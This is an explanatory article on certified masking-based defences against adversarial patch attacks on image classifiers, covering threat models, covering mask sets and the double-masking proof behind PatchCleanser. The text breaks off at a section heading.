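# Masking-based recovery defences against adversarial patches: how PatchCleanser and PatchCURE certify predictions, and where the certificates stop

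## Patch attacks and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker fully controls and sets to make an image classifier err. The classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Earlier attacks on these networks mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch attack makes a visible change but confines it to one region. An attacker can therefore carry it out in the physical world by putting up a sticker, without having to adjust every pixel a camera will record.

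Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the attack in *Adversarial Patch* with a sticker printed on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16, a standard network, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a trial patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". Averaging over many scenes makes the patch independent of any particular one, so an attacker can use it without knowing the room or the lighting. A plain picture of a toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues suspect that the patch works because a training photograph may contain several objects but its label names only one, so the network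 learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one.

An attacker who can fit the patch to one particular photograph needs to cover only a small part of it. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites one such attack, LaVAN, which uses a square covering about 2% of the picture to reduce accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, the 1,000-class photograph collection that serves as the main benchmark here. The worry in practice is something like the example in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Xiang and Mittal), where a patch on a stop sign changes the predicted label to a speed limit of 80.

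### The threat model

A proof about attacks has to begin with a list of the attacks it covers, which security researchers call a threat model. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use the following one, given here with one letter changed for clarity:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot z \;:\; z \in \mathcal{X},\ r \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

The clean image $x$ is an array of colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all such arrays. The map $r$ has the same width and height as the image, with zeros inside the patch and ones everywhere else. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains one such map for each patch position the attacker may choose. The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so $r \odot x$ keeps the clean image outside the patch, and $(1-r) \odot z$ fills the inside from $z$, which can be any image.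 The set $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$ contains every image the attacker can make from $x$.

The usual test case on ImageNet is a 32×32-pixel square on a 224×224 image, which covers 2% of the area (hence "2% patch"). The square has 193×193 = 37,249 possible positions. At each position the attacker sets 3,072 colour values, and with 256 levels per value, the number of different patches has roughly 7,400 digits.

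The attacker also knows everything about the defence, including the network's weights, and succeeds by causing any wrong label. The defender knows an upper bound on the patch's size. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a guarantee against squares also covers any shape that fits inside the square, since the attacker can leave some of the pixels unchanged.

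Under the formula, the attacker can change pixels freely inside the patch but none outside it. A real sticker that casts a shadow or shifts the camera's exposure therefore produces an image outside the set. The restriction to a single patch is also a simplification. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 defences, note that a determined attacker could put up several patches, and that a patch takes up more of the picture as a vehicle drives towards it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) still work with one square patch in *MRCert*.

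### Why attacking a defence is a poor way to test it

Judging a defence by attacking it and counting the errors can be badly misleading, as two early defences show. Digital Watermarking measured how strongly each pixel influenced the classifier's loss, looked for unusually dense clusters of influential pixels, and blanked them out. Local Gradient Smoothing damped the image wherever neighbouring pixels differed sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Both held up reasonably well against a standard attack that was not adapted to them. With patches of 42×42 pixels on ImageNet, accuracy stayed at 56% for Digital Watermarking and 78% for Local Gradient Smoothing.

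Chiang and colleagues then let the attacker optimise the patch taking the defence into account, and accuracy fell to 13% and 14%. This required only modest changes to the attack. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they computed the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the patch's pixels) through the smoothing step. The blanking step in Digital Watermarking has no usable gradient, so they computed the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. The attacker was also weak, because it could place patches only in the corners of the image.

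Newer heuristics have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which studies networks that locate objects as well as name them, reports that attacks designed around the defence could still substantially bypass existing methods. SAC was easily defeated, while PAD remained robust. PAD's result is encouraging, but a new attack could still break it, as happened with Local Gradient Smoothing, which had also looked sound.

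### Certificates and the numbers that report them

A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists. Write $D$ for the defended classifier, meaning the network together with whatever procedure surrounds it, and $y$ for the true label of $x$. The image has a certificate if

$$D(x') = D(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x).$$

A certificate covers every attack within the threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

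Two percentages summarise a defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified robust accuracy is the share for which the condition above provably holds. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to change nothing. It is also a lower bound on accuracy against the best possible attack, since an image without a certificate may still be safe. Testing with actual attacks gives an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tracks the number of images the defence can process per second, because masking defences sacrifice speed for robustness.

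The condition as written describes recovery: the defence must return the right label whatever the patch. Detection is a weaker requirement, because the defence may respond to an attacked image either with $y$ or with an alarm and no label. Certified percentages for detection and recovery are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same images and for the same patch size. The detection method HiCert, from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), can even certify some images that the classifier gets wrong. It does so by guaranteeing an alarm for the image and all its patched versions, but the alarm does not provide the right label.

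### Two ways to recover the label

Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified defence against patches. For each possible patch position, they let the pixels under the patch take any value and computed, layer by layer, an interval containing every value that each number inside the network could then take. They certified the image if, for every position, the true label's lowest possible score was at least as high as every other label's highest. The method is sound, but its intervals are wider than necessary. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, it certified 30.3% of images against 5×5 patches, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%, and it required too much computation for ImageNet.

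Later work on recovery mostly took one of two other routes, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) call voting-based and masking-based in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*.

A voting-based defence cuts the image into many small pieces, classifies each piece separately and counts one vote per piece. In the version that Levine and Feizi found most robust, a piece is a narrow vertical band of pixels with the rest of the picture blanked out. A small patch can overlap only a limited number of bands, so it cannot change the result if the winning label leads by enough votes.

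The same idea works inside a network, where the pieces are internal features. A feature's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, another standard network, the receptive field spans 483×483 pixels, which is larger than a 224×224 picture, so a small patch can reach most of the features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that patches covering 3% of the pixels made this network misclassify 99.9% of a sample of ImageNet pictures. They responded by using a network with small receptive fields, so that the patch corrupts only a few features, and combining the features with a rule that removes the abnormally large ones.

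The drawback is that a narrow band, or a feature with a small receptive field, carries little information about what the picture shows. The survey by Xiang and colleagues reports that such defences have a clean accuracy of around 50–70% on ImageNet, compared with more than 80% for good undefended networks. Their lower clean accuracy also limits their certified accuracy, which cannot exceed it.

A masking-based defence runs an ordinary strong classifier on a copy of the image in which a blank rectangle is meant to cover the whole patch. If it does, none of the attacker's changes reach the classifier. The classifier can be any model, with receptive fields of any size, provided it still recognises a partly hidden object. (PatchGuard also uses masking, but it removes features inside the network rather than pixels.) Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the defence has to run the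 classifier on many copies of the image, each masked in a different place. For the strongest defences, the survey reports 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

### Minority Reports: a mask that slides and an alarm

The survey names *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) as the first masking defence with a certificate. The defence is designed for detection only. In one example, the images are handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and the patch is at most 5×5. The defence slides a 7×7 mask over the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each of the 22×22 positions, which gives a grid of 484 predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the patch, it covers the patch completely at three neighbouring positions in each direction. The attacker therefore cannot influence a 3×3 block of predictions in the grid, and if the classifier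 copes well with hidden pixels, all nine are the true digit.

Next, the defence checks every 3×3 block in the grid. If the nine predictions in a block agree, the block votes for that label; otherwise it abstains. If all the votes are for one label, the defence returns it. If they are for two or more, it raises the alarm. The block that hides the patch still votes for the true label, so any vote the attacker wins for a wrong label raises the alarm.

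The certificate follows from the same reasoning. Suppose every block votes for the true label on the clean image. Wherever the attacker then places the patch, at least one block is unaffected and still votes for the true label, so the outcome is either the true label or an alarm. A single abstention invalidates this argument, because the attacker could place the patch where the abstaining block would have hidden it. In the worst case, the patch could then change all the other votes to a wrong label, leaving no vote for the true label to trigger the alarm.

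Requiring nine identical predictions is rigid, so the full version drops the lowest confidence score in each block, averages the rest, and records a vote if the average passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms on clean images but also fewer certificates. On CIFAR-10, the certified share ranged from 43.8% to 77.6%, depending on the threshold McCoyd and colleagues chose.

The scheme as described has a gap at the image border. Fewer than nine mask positions cover a patch flush with the edge, and only one covers a patch in the corner, which leaves no block wholly out of the attacker's reach. Letting the mask run two pixels past the edge would close the gap. The defender also has to know the patch's shape and maximum size beforehand.

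The more serious weakness is that the certificate counts an alarm as a success, so it does nothing to stop an attacker from causing alarms. A patch that gets even one block classified with a wrong label makes the defence abstain, and an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering can do this every time. That may be tolerable where a person can look at the flagged pictures, but Xiang and colleagues note in the PatchCleanser paper that it is not tolerable in a car with no human driver to take over.

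To recover a prediction, the defence must choose one label from a grid of conflicting predictions, and neither the most common label nor the rarest is a safe choice. Most mask positions miss the patch, so the most common label is often the attacker's. The rarest label can also be wrong, because in the worst case the attacker controls 475 of the 484 predictions in the digit example, enough to create a second small cluster with another wrong label. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a dog picture whose masked copies are labelled "dog", "cat" and "fox". At least one of those copies is free of the patch, and the classifier has very likely labelled it correctly, but with the patch's location unknown, the three labels are not enough to identify that copy.

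## Choosing masks that cover every possible patch

A masking defence is guaranteed a patch-free copy of the image only if, for every possible patch position, some mask hides the whole patch. The defender can choose masks that meet this condition before seeing any images, because coverage depends only on the sizes of the image, patch and masks, and on where the masks are placed.

### The covering property

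A mask can be written in the same way as a patch position $r$, as an array $M$ with zeros where it blanks out pixels and ones everywhere else. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues call a set of masks $\mathcal{M}$ "R-covering" if

$$\forall r \in \mathcal{R} \;\; \exists M \in \mathcal{M} : \quad M[i,j] \le r[i,j] \;\text{ for every pixel } (i,j).$$

All the entries are 0 or 1, so the inequality only requires $M$ to be 0 where $r$ is 0, which is under the patch. A covering mask set is therefore one in which every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one mask.

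Applying such a mask to an attacked image $x' = r \odot x + (1-r) \odot z$ shows why it removes the attack completely:

$$M \odot x' = M \odot r \odot x + M \odot (1-r) \odot z = M \odot x.$$

The term with $z$ vanishes because $M$ is 0 everywhere under the patch. The other term reduces to $M \odot x$ because $r$ is 1 wherever $M$ is 1. The classifier therefore returns the same label as for the clean image under that mask. (Multiplying by zero paints the mask black, but any colour fixed in advance would do.)

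When a second mask is added, the attacked and clean images are still identical under the pair if either mask covers the patch. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CertVLA*, which adapts masking to robots that choose their movements from camera images. PatchCleanser also needs this property because it applies masks two at a time.

A set of masks can cover every pixel and still fail the definition, which requires a single mask to wholly cover the patch. For example, three two-pixel masks laid side by side and applied one at a time cover every pixel in a strip of six, numbered 0 to 5. But a two-pixel patch on pixels 1 and 2 has one pixel under the first mask and one under the second, so every masked copy still contains at least one pixel of the patch.

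### Moving the mask by more than one pixel

The simplest covering set has one patch-sized mask for every position the patch could take. A 24×24 mask has 201×201 = 40,401 possible positions on a 224×224 image, and each would need its own run of the classifier. Xiang and colleagues reject this as too much computation. Minority Reports could move its mask one pixel at a time on handwritten digits because those images are only 28 pixels wide.

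PatchCleanser instead uses masks somewhat larger than the patch and moves them in larger steps. The construction is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let the image be a strip of $n$ pixels, the patch $p$ adjacent pixels and the mask $m$ adjacent pixels. The first mask starts at pixel 0 and hides pixels 0 to $m-1$. Each further mask starts $s$ pixels after the previous one, where $s$ is called the stride, and a last mask sits flush with the far end. The starting pixels are

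$$I = \left\{0,\; s,\; 2s,\; \ldots,\; \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-m}{s} \right\rfloor s \right\} \cup \{\,n-m\,\}.$$

The last mask is there because a whole number of strides may stop short of the end of the strip.

The longest patch guaranteed to lie inside a single mask, wherever it is on the strip, is $m-s+1$ pixels long. To prove that every patch up to this length is covered, take any such patch and find the last mask that starts at or before its first pixel. If that is the final mask, it runs to the end of the strip and so contains the patch.

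Otherwise there is a next mask, and it starts after the patch does. If the earlier mask did not contain the patch, the patch would extend past that mask's right-hand end. It would then cover the entire overlap between the two masks, which is at least $m-s$ pixels long, and at least one more pixel on each side, so it would be at least $m-s+2$ pixels long. A patch of $m-s+1$ pixels is too short for that, so the earlier mask must contain it.

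Turned round, the result gives the smallest safe mask for a known patch:

$$m = p + s - 1.$$

This formula leaves no margin for a larger patch. Where two masks are a full stride apart, a patch one pixel longer than assumed can extend past both ends of their overlap, so that neither mask fully covers it.

On the six-pixel strip with a two-pixel patch, a stride of 1 gives five masks, each two pixels wide. With a stride of 2, three masks are enough, but each must be three pixels wide. They hide pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5.

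### From a mask budget to a stride

In practice the defender usually starts from the number of masks $k$ that the available computing time allows, and works out the stride from that. A patch of $p$ pixels can start at any of $n-p+1$ pixels. A mask of $m$ pixels hides the patch completely for $m-p+1$ of these starting points, which is exactly $s$ of them. Together, $k$ masks can deal with at most $ks$ starting points, so $ks$ has to be at least $n-p+1$. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

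$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest stride also gives the smallest mask. Because of the rounding, the formula sometimes produces fewer masks than the budget allows: on the six-pixel strip, a budget of four gives a stride of 2 and the same three masks as before.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea geometrically. A mask hides a patch exactly when the patch's centre falls within the mask's inner zone, which is the mask shrunk by half a patch on every side. The masks cover every possible patch when these inner zones tile the image, so the masks themselves overlap.

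### Two dimensions and the standard case

A square mask contains a square patch if it covers the patch both horizontally and vertically. The defender can therefore apply the one-dimensional formulas to each axis separately and combine every horizontal starting point with every vertical one. With $k$ masks per side, this gives at most $k^2$ masks.

For the 2% patch on ImageNet, $n = 224$ and $p = 32$. PatchCleanser's default is $k = 6$, so

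$$s = \left\lceil \tfrac{193}{6} \right\rceil = 33, \qquad m = 32 + 33 - 1 = 64.$$

Along each side, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one starts at 160 because a full stride, to 165, would push it past the edge of the image. This gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image. Moving a patch-sized mask one pixel at a time would take 37,249 masks.

At least 36 masks of 64×64 pixels are needed, however they are arranged. To see why, we can place 36 patches so that their top-left corners form a grid, 33 pixels apart in both directions. Any two of these patches together span at least 65 pixels in one direction, so no single mask can cover both, and each patch needs its own mask. The formula that Lyu and colleagues give for the minimum yields seven masks per side instead of six, because they tile the full width of the image, including places where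 a patch centred there would extend past the edge.

With $k = 3$ the same steps give $s = 65$ and $m = 96$, with masks starting at pixels 0, 65 and 128. There are only 9 masks, but each is 96×96 pixels and hides about 18% of the image.

The table gives the formulas' results for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. The last column shows the largest share of the image that two masks can hide together.

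| Masks per side | Stride | Mask size | Number of masks | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128×128 | 4 | 33% | 63% |
| 3 | 65 | 96×96 | 9 | 18% | 37% |
| 4 | 49 | 80×80 | 16 | 13% | 26% |
| 6 | 33 | 64×64 | 36 | 8% | 16% |
| 12 | 17 | 48×48 | 144 | 5% | 9% |
| 193 | 1 | 32×32 | 37,249 | 2% | 4% |

If there are fewer masks, each has to be larger, so a pair of them can hide more of the picture. This makes certification harder because PatchCleanser certifies a prediction only if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including the pair that hides most of the object. A pair can remove more than a third of the picture with 9 masks, but at most a sixth with 36.

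### What the defender chooses, and what it costs

Three numbers determine the mask set: the image size, the largest patch to defend against, and the number of masks. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, which extends the method to images with several labels, describe the patch size as the threat level and the number of masks as the computing budget. Apart from rounding, the three are related by

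$$\frac{m}{n} \approx \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{p}{n}.$$

Because of the term $1/k$, using fewer masks requires larger ones, however small the patch is. With six masks per side, each must span about a sixth of the image's width even against a patch of a single pixel. Doubling $k$ roughly halves the margin by which the mask exceeds the patch, but it quadruples the number of masks and multiplies the number of pairs by about sixteen. Going from 9 masks to 36 takes 32 pixels off the side of each mask, while going from 36 to 144 takes off only 16. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy first rises sharply with the number of masks and then levels off, while running time keeps growing.

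Defending against a larger patch either lowers accuracy or takes more time. If the patch's side doubles from 32 to 64 pixels and the defender keeps 36 masks, each mask grows to 90×90 pixels and hides 16% of the image, twice as much as before. The defender can instead keep the masks small and place them closer together. Against a 48×48 patch, 64×64 masks still work, but the stride drops to 17 pixels and the set grows to 121 masks.

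The classifier usually determines the image size, and a higher resolution does not by itself reduce the number of masks or the share of the image each one hides. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 masks at each of two resolutions. For a 5×5 patch on 32×32 images, the masks are 9×9 with a stride of 5. For a 20×20 patch on 128×128 images, they are 38×38 with a stride of 19. In both cases the patch covers 2.4% of the image and each mask hides 8–9%. If the defender resizes images before masking them, the assumed patch size has to hold for the resized image, where interpolation may have blended the patch's colours into neighbouring pixels.

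Lu and colleagues tested these trade-offs on two robot-control models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. With the patch size fixed, using more and smaller masks raised the share of tasks that each robot-control model completed with a certificate. With the mask size fixed, larger patches lowered that share. Another test kept an 8×8 grid of masks and only made the masks larger. Certified success fell, and because the number of masks stayed the same, the fall came from the larger area hidden. The fall was larger for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0, which suggests that the best number of masks depends on the model as well as on the geometry.

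The percentage hidden also doesn't show which part of the picture is missing. A traffic sign often differs from similar signs only in a small symbol at the centre, and one mask can hide all of it. Speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80, for example, look the same when the digits are hidden. When Saxena and colleagues tested single masks on a small network trained in the ordinary way, the error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and 50–59% with each of the four masks over the centre.

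The defender can't leave out the troublesome masks, because the attacker could then put the patch where only those masks would have hidden it. Few patch positions are hidden by more than one mask. In the standard case, the six masks along each axis can cover 6×33 = 198 starting points and the patch has 193, so only five are covered twice. In two dimensions, about 95% of patch positions lie wholly inside just one of the 36 masks. The attacker may therefore influence 35 of PatchCleanser's 36 predictions, usually leaving only one out of reach, whereas Minority Reports usually had nine.

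## Recovering the label with two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser uses double masking to find the prediction that the attacker could not influence. After applying one mask, it adds a second in different positions and checks whether the label changes. If the first mask already hides the patch, the second only removes a little more of the clean image, and a good classifier keeps its answer. If the first mask misses the patch, at least one of the second masks will hide it. The classifier then usually gives the true label, so the label changes if it was wrong under the first mask alone.

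### Why one round is not enough

Suppose the classifier labels 35 of the 36 one-masked images "cat" and the remaining one "dog". The picture may show a dog, with a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat" whenever it is visible, and only one mask hides the patch. Or the picture may show a cat with no patch, and one mask covers the cat's head, so the classifier mistakes the rest for a dog. The 36 labels are the same in both situations but the right answers differ, so any rule that uses only these labels must get one of the two pictures wrong.

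A classifier that labels clean images correctly under any single mask would not make this mistake, but the ambiguity would remain. An attacker could put a weak patch on the cat picture that changes the label to "dog" under one mask and leaves it as "cat" under the other 35. The majority label would then be correct, even though the count is the same 35 to one as before.

Lyu and colleagues claim that one round is enough if every possible patch lies inside several masks, say $k$ of them. When the predictions disagree, their rule is to look for a label that appears exactly $k$ times. This is one of several alternatives to double masking that need less computation. But an attacker who controls all the other predictions could make a wrong label appear $k$ times too. The paper's theorems do not rule this out because they concern only how many masks cover a patch.

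### The procedure

Double masking takes an image, a base classifier and a covering mask set, and works as follows.

1. Apply each mask in the set to the image separately and classify every one-masked image. If all the predictions agree, return that label and stop.
2. Otherwise, call the most common label the majority label. Every prediction with a different label is a dissenter ("disagreer" in the paper).
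3. Take the dissenters one at a time. Leave the dissenter's mask in place, add each mask in the set as a second mask, and classify these two-masked images. If all the predictions agree, return the dissenter's label and stop. Otherwise discard this dissenter and try the next.
4. If no dissenter passes, return the majority label.

The majority label is the most common label, even if it accounts for fewer than half of the predictions. The second masks in step 3 include the dissenter's own mask. Applying that mask again leaves the image unchanged, so the model predicts the dissenter's label again. If all the second-round predictions agree, they must therefore agree on that label.

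The defence returns the majority label unless a minority label stays the same under every second mask. This suits clean images, where the majority label is usually right. But a wrong minority label can also meet this condition. If one mask hides the cat's head, the classifier may predict "dog" whichever second mask is added. The defence then returns "dog" for an unattacked picture of a cat, even though 35 of the 36 first-round predictions were right.

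Such errors probably explain much of the drop in accuracy that Saxena and colleagues report for traffic signs. Double masking lowered an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on unattacked signs from 99.2% to 96.1%.

### An example with six pixels

The six-pixel strip from the previous section has three masks, A (pixels 0–2), B (pixels 2–4) and C (pixels 3–5). The strip shows a dog, and the attacker controls pixels 0 and 1. Only mask A hides this patch.

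We assume the classifier labels the clean strip "dog" under every mask and every pair of masks. This is unrealistic for such a short strip, because A and C together blank out all six pixels, but it lets us follow the logic. The table shows the labels for two patches. The strong patch produces "cat" whenever it is visible, and the weak patch does the same except under mask B.

| Masks applied | Pixels still visible | Patch hidden? | Label with strong patch | Label with weak patch |
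|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | yes | dog | dog |
| B | 0, 1, 5 | no | cat | dog |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | no | cat | cat |
| A and B | 5 | yes | dog | not needed |
| A and C | none | yes | dog | dog |
| B and C | 0, 1 | no | not needed | cat |

With the strong patch, two of the three first-round predictions are "cat", and the one under mask A is "dog". In round two, the defence keeps mask A in place and adds each of the three masks in turn. Mask A hides the patch throughout, so every prediction is "dog". Because these all match the first-round prediction under mask A, the defence returns "dog" instead of the majority label, "cat".

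With the weak patch, the majority label is "dog" and the only dissenting prediction is "cat", under mask C. Adding mask B leaves the patch visible and the label at "cat", but adding mask A hides the patch and changes the label to "dog". Because these second-round predictions disagree, the defence discards "cat" and returns the majority label, "dog". A stronger patch could not have prevented "cat" from being discarded in round two, because mask A covers the whole patch.

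### Two-mask correctness and the proof

The assumption about the clean strip is the condition on which the guarantee rests. Xiang and colleagues call it two-mask correctness. Write $F$ for the base classifier and $\mathcal{M}$ for the mask set. The classifier has two-mask correctness on a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$F(x \odot M_0 \odot M_1) = y \quad \text{for all } M_0, M_1 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

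The two masks may be the same one, so the condition also requires the right label under each mask alone. It does not require the right label on the unmasked image, which double masking never classifies.

The theorem is that if $\mathcal{M}$ is a covering mask set and $F$ has two-mask correctness on $x$, then double masking returns $y$ for every attacked image $x' \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$.

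To prove it, take any such $x'$. Because $\mathcal{M}$ is covering, it contains a mask $M^*$ that hides the whole patch. As we saw, the attacked and clean images are identical under $M^*$, with or without a second mask. Hence

$$F(x' \odot M^* \odot M) = F(x \odot M^* \odot M) = y \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The first equality holds by the covering property and the second by two-mask correctness. The rest of the proof follows from this line and the steps of the procedure.

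The line implies that if $M^*$ is the first mask, all the second-round predictions are $y$. The order of the two masks makes no difference to the image, so adding $M^*$ after any other mask also gives $y$. We can arrange all the two-mask predictions for the attacked image in a square table, with a row for each first mask and a column for each second mask. The row and column for $M^*$ contain only $y$, so every row has at least one $y$.

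The procedure can end in three ways.

Suppose the procedure ends in round one because all the one-mask predictions agree. One of them is the prediction under $M^*$, which is the true label $y$ (set $M = M^*$ in the line above), so they must all be $y$.

Suppose instead that it ends in round two by returning a dissenter's label. All the predictions in that dissenter's row then agree. The row includes the prediction with $M^*$ as the second mask, which is $y$, so the label they agree on must be $y$. This holds whether or not the dissenter's own mask hides the patch.

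In the remaining case, no dissenter passes and the procedure returns the majority label in step 4. If this label were wrong, the prediction under $M^*$, which is $y$, would differ from it and count as a dissenter. Round two would then have found $y$ under every second mask, and the procedure would have returned $y$ in step 3 without reaching step 4. The majority label must therefore be $y$.

The procedure always ends in one of these ways, so it always returns $y$. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues summarize the result as an implication: if every two-mask prediction on the clean image is right, then every attacked version has some first mask under which all second-round predictions are right. Because the two masks are symmetric, no wrong label can pass the same test.

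### What the proof depends on

If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, there may be no mask $M^*$, and the first equality fails. The attacker may then be able to make all 36 one-mask predictions "cat". The defence would return "cat" in round one, with no disagreement to suggest an attack.

The second equality can fail if the classifier makes mistakes under some pairs of masks. Being right under each mask alone is enough for the round-one exit but not for the others. In the six-pixel example, suppose the classifier labels the clean strip "wolf" when A and B are both in place. With the strong patch, the classifier still gives the correct label, "dog", under A, but adding B in round two changes the label to "wolf", so the defence discards "dog". No other disagreeing prediction remains, so the defence returns the attacker's label, "cat".

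The proof makes no assumption about what the classifier outputs while the patch is visible, so it holds for any attacker in the threat model and any type of classifier. The classifier must be deterministic, however, because the first equality holds only if two identical masked images get the same label. The proof also requires the defence to return a single label, so it fails when the defence returns a list of several labels.

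The guarantee holds whichever label the defence uses as the default, because the last part of the proof only needs round two to test every prediction that differs from it. The defence can therefore break ties arbitrarily. Using the majority label saves time by leaving fewer dissenting predictions to test, and it is the sensible choice on clean images.

### Certifying an image

Under the theorem, certification requires only a finite check on the clean image. The tester first confirms that the mask set is covering, then runs the classifier on the image under every pair of masks and compares each prediction with the true label. The image is certified if every prediction is correct. Otherwise, the pseudocode in the PatchCleanser paper marks it as "possibly vulnerable".

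The pseudocode goes through all $36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$ ordered pairs, but the order of the masks is irrelevant. Saxena and colleagues count the distinct images: 630 pairs of different masks plus 36 single masks, which makes 666. In general, a set of $N$ masks produces

$$\binom{N}{2} + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

of them. That is 45 images for 9 masks and 10,440 for 144 masks.

The tester never has to build an attacked image. For the 2% patch on ImageNet, 666 runs of the classifier cover all 37,249 patch positions and every possible pixel pattern at each one. Checking the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes at most about 33 million runs, and fewer in practice, because the tester can stop checking an image after its first wrong prediction.

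Labelling an image in use normally takes far fewer runs. If all the one-mask predictions agree, as they usually do on a clean image, 36 runs are enough. If one prediction disagrees, the defence combines its mask with each of the other 35, for a total of 71 runs.

In the worst case, all 36 one-mask predictions are different. That leaves 35 dissenters, and testing them all covers every pair of masks. If the defence stores its results so that it never classifies the same image twice, the total is again 666 classifications. If the predictions contain only two labels, there can be at most 18 dissenters, and the total is at most 513.

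In the worst case, the number of runs thus grows with the square of the number of masks, as Xiang and colleagues note. The certificate guarantees the label but not the time needed to find it, so an attacker who cannot change the label of a certified image may still be able to slow the defence with a patch that produces many different labels in round one.

### What a wrong pair does and does not show

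Two-mask correctness is sufficient for the guarantee, but an image that fails the check can still be safe from every patch in the threat model.

One reason is that the proof lets the attacker choose any label whenever the patch is visible, but real classifiers are not that easy to control. Suppose again that the clean strip gets the label "wolf" under A and B together, but that the attacker can produce only the weak patch. The majority label is "dog", and the defence still rejects the "cat" label under mask C when it adds A in round two. It therefore returns the right label despite the wrong one under A and B. To prove that no stronger patch exists, however, the tester would have to examine how the classifier responds to every possible patch, which the check on masked clean images avoids.

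A mask pair that gets the wrong label also endangers only some patch positions. The proof for a given patch uses only the pairs that include $M^*$, the mask that hides it. *PatchDEMUX* separately states that if every pair containing a certain mask gets the right label, double masking is safe from any patch inside that mask. With 36 standard masks, one wrong pair leaves 34 masks whose pairs all get the right label. Each mask hides 33×33 = 1,089 of the 37,249 possible patch positions, so the wrong pair exposes at most 6% of them. The image still loses its certificate, as it should, because the attacker chooses where to put the patch.

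PatchDEMUX uses this finer information for pictures that contain several objects, each with its own label. A bicycle may be vulnerable to a patch in one corner and a person to a patch in another, but a single patch can't be in both places. By tracking the vulnerable positions, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal raised the certified average precision (a score that reflects both missed objects and false ones) from 41.8% to 44.9% on a standard collection of everyday scenes.

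Xiang and colleagues also compared certified accuracy with accuracy under actual attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. PatchCleanser certified 63.6% of the images. It labelled 77.2% correctly under a fairly light attack that tried one patch location per image. A stronger attack with ten locations and twice as many optimisation steps reduced this to 69.9%.

So about 6% of the images survived the stronger attack without a certificate. Some of them may be safe, but this experiment can't show how many, because Xiang and colleagues designed the patches to fool the undefended classifier and then tested them on PatchCleanser. Patches designed against double masking would probably have lowered the share of surviving images further, though never below 63.6%.

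### Why certification needs the true label

Double masking can run on any image because it only compares predictions with one another, whereas certification compares them with the label $y$, which someone has to supply. Xiang and colleagues draw the same distinction in the PatchCURE paper, saying that the defence can be deployed, while the certification procedure is for evaluating it on labelled images.

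If all 666 predictions on a clean image agree, a patch cannot change the answer, but the tester still needs the true label to check that the answer is correct. Suppose that a clean picture shows a wolf and the classifier predicts "husky" under every pair of masks. The proof still holds with "husky" in place of $y$, so double masking will return this wrong label whatever patch the attacker adds.

Once the defence is in use, the theorem's conditions are hard to check because the true label is unknown and the image may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore say in the PatchCleanser paper that they do not aim to guarantee the result for individual images in the wild. They use the certified share of a labelled test set to estimate how robust the defence will be on such images. The defence returns a label for every image without indicating whether the theorem's conditions hold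 for it.

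## Certifying a test set and reading the result

In the USENIX Security 2022 version of the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet's validation images against the 2% patch. The best earlier defence in their comparison certified 26.0%. They credit the gain to PatchCleanser's ability to work with any strong classifier. Later experiments show that this explanation is about half right.

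### The 2022 evaluation

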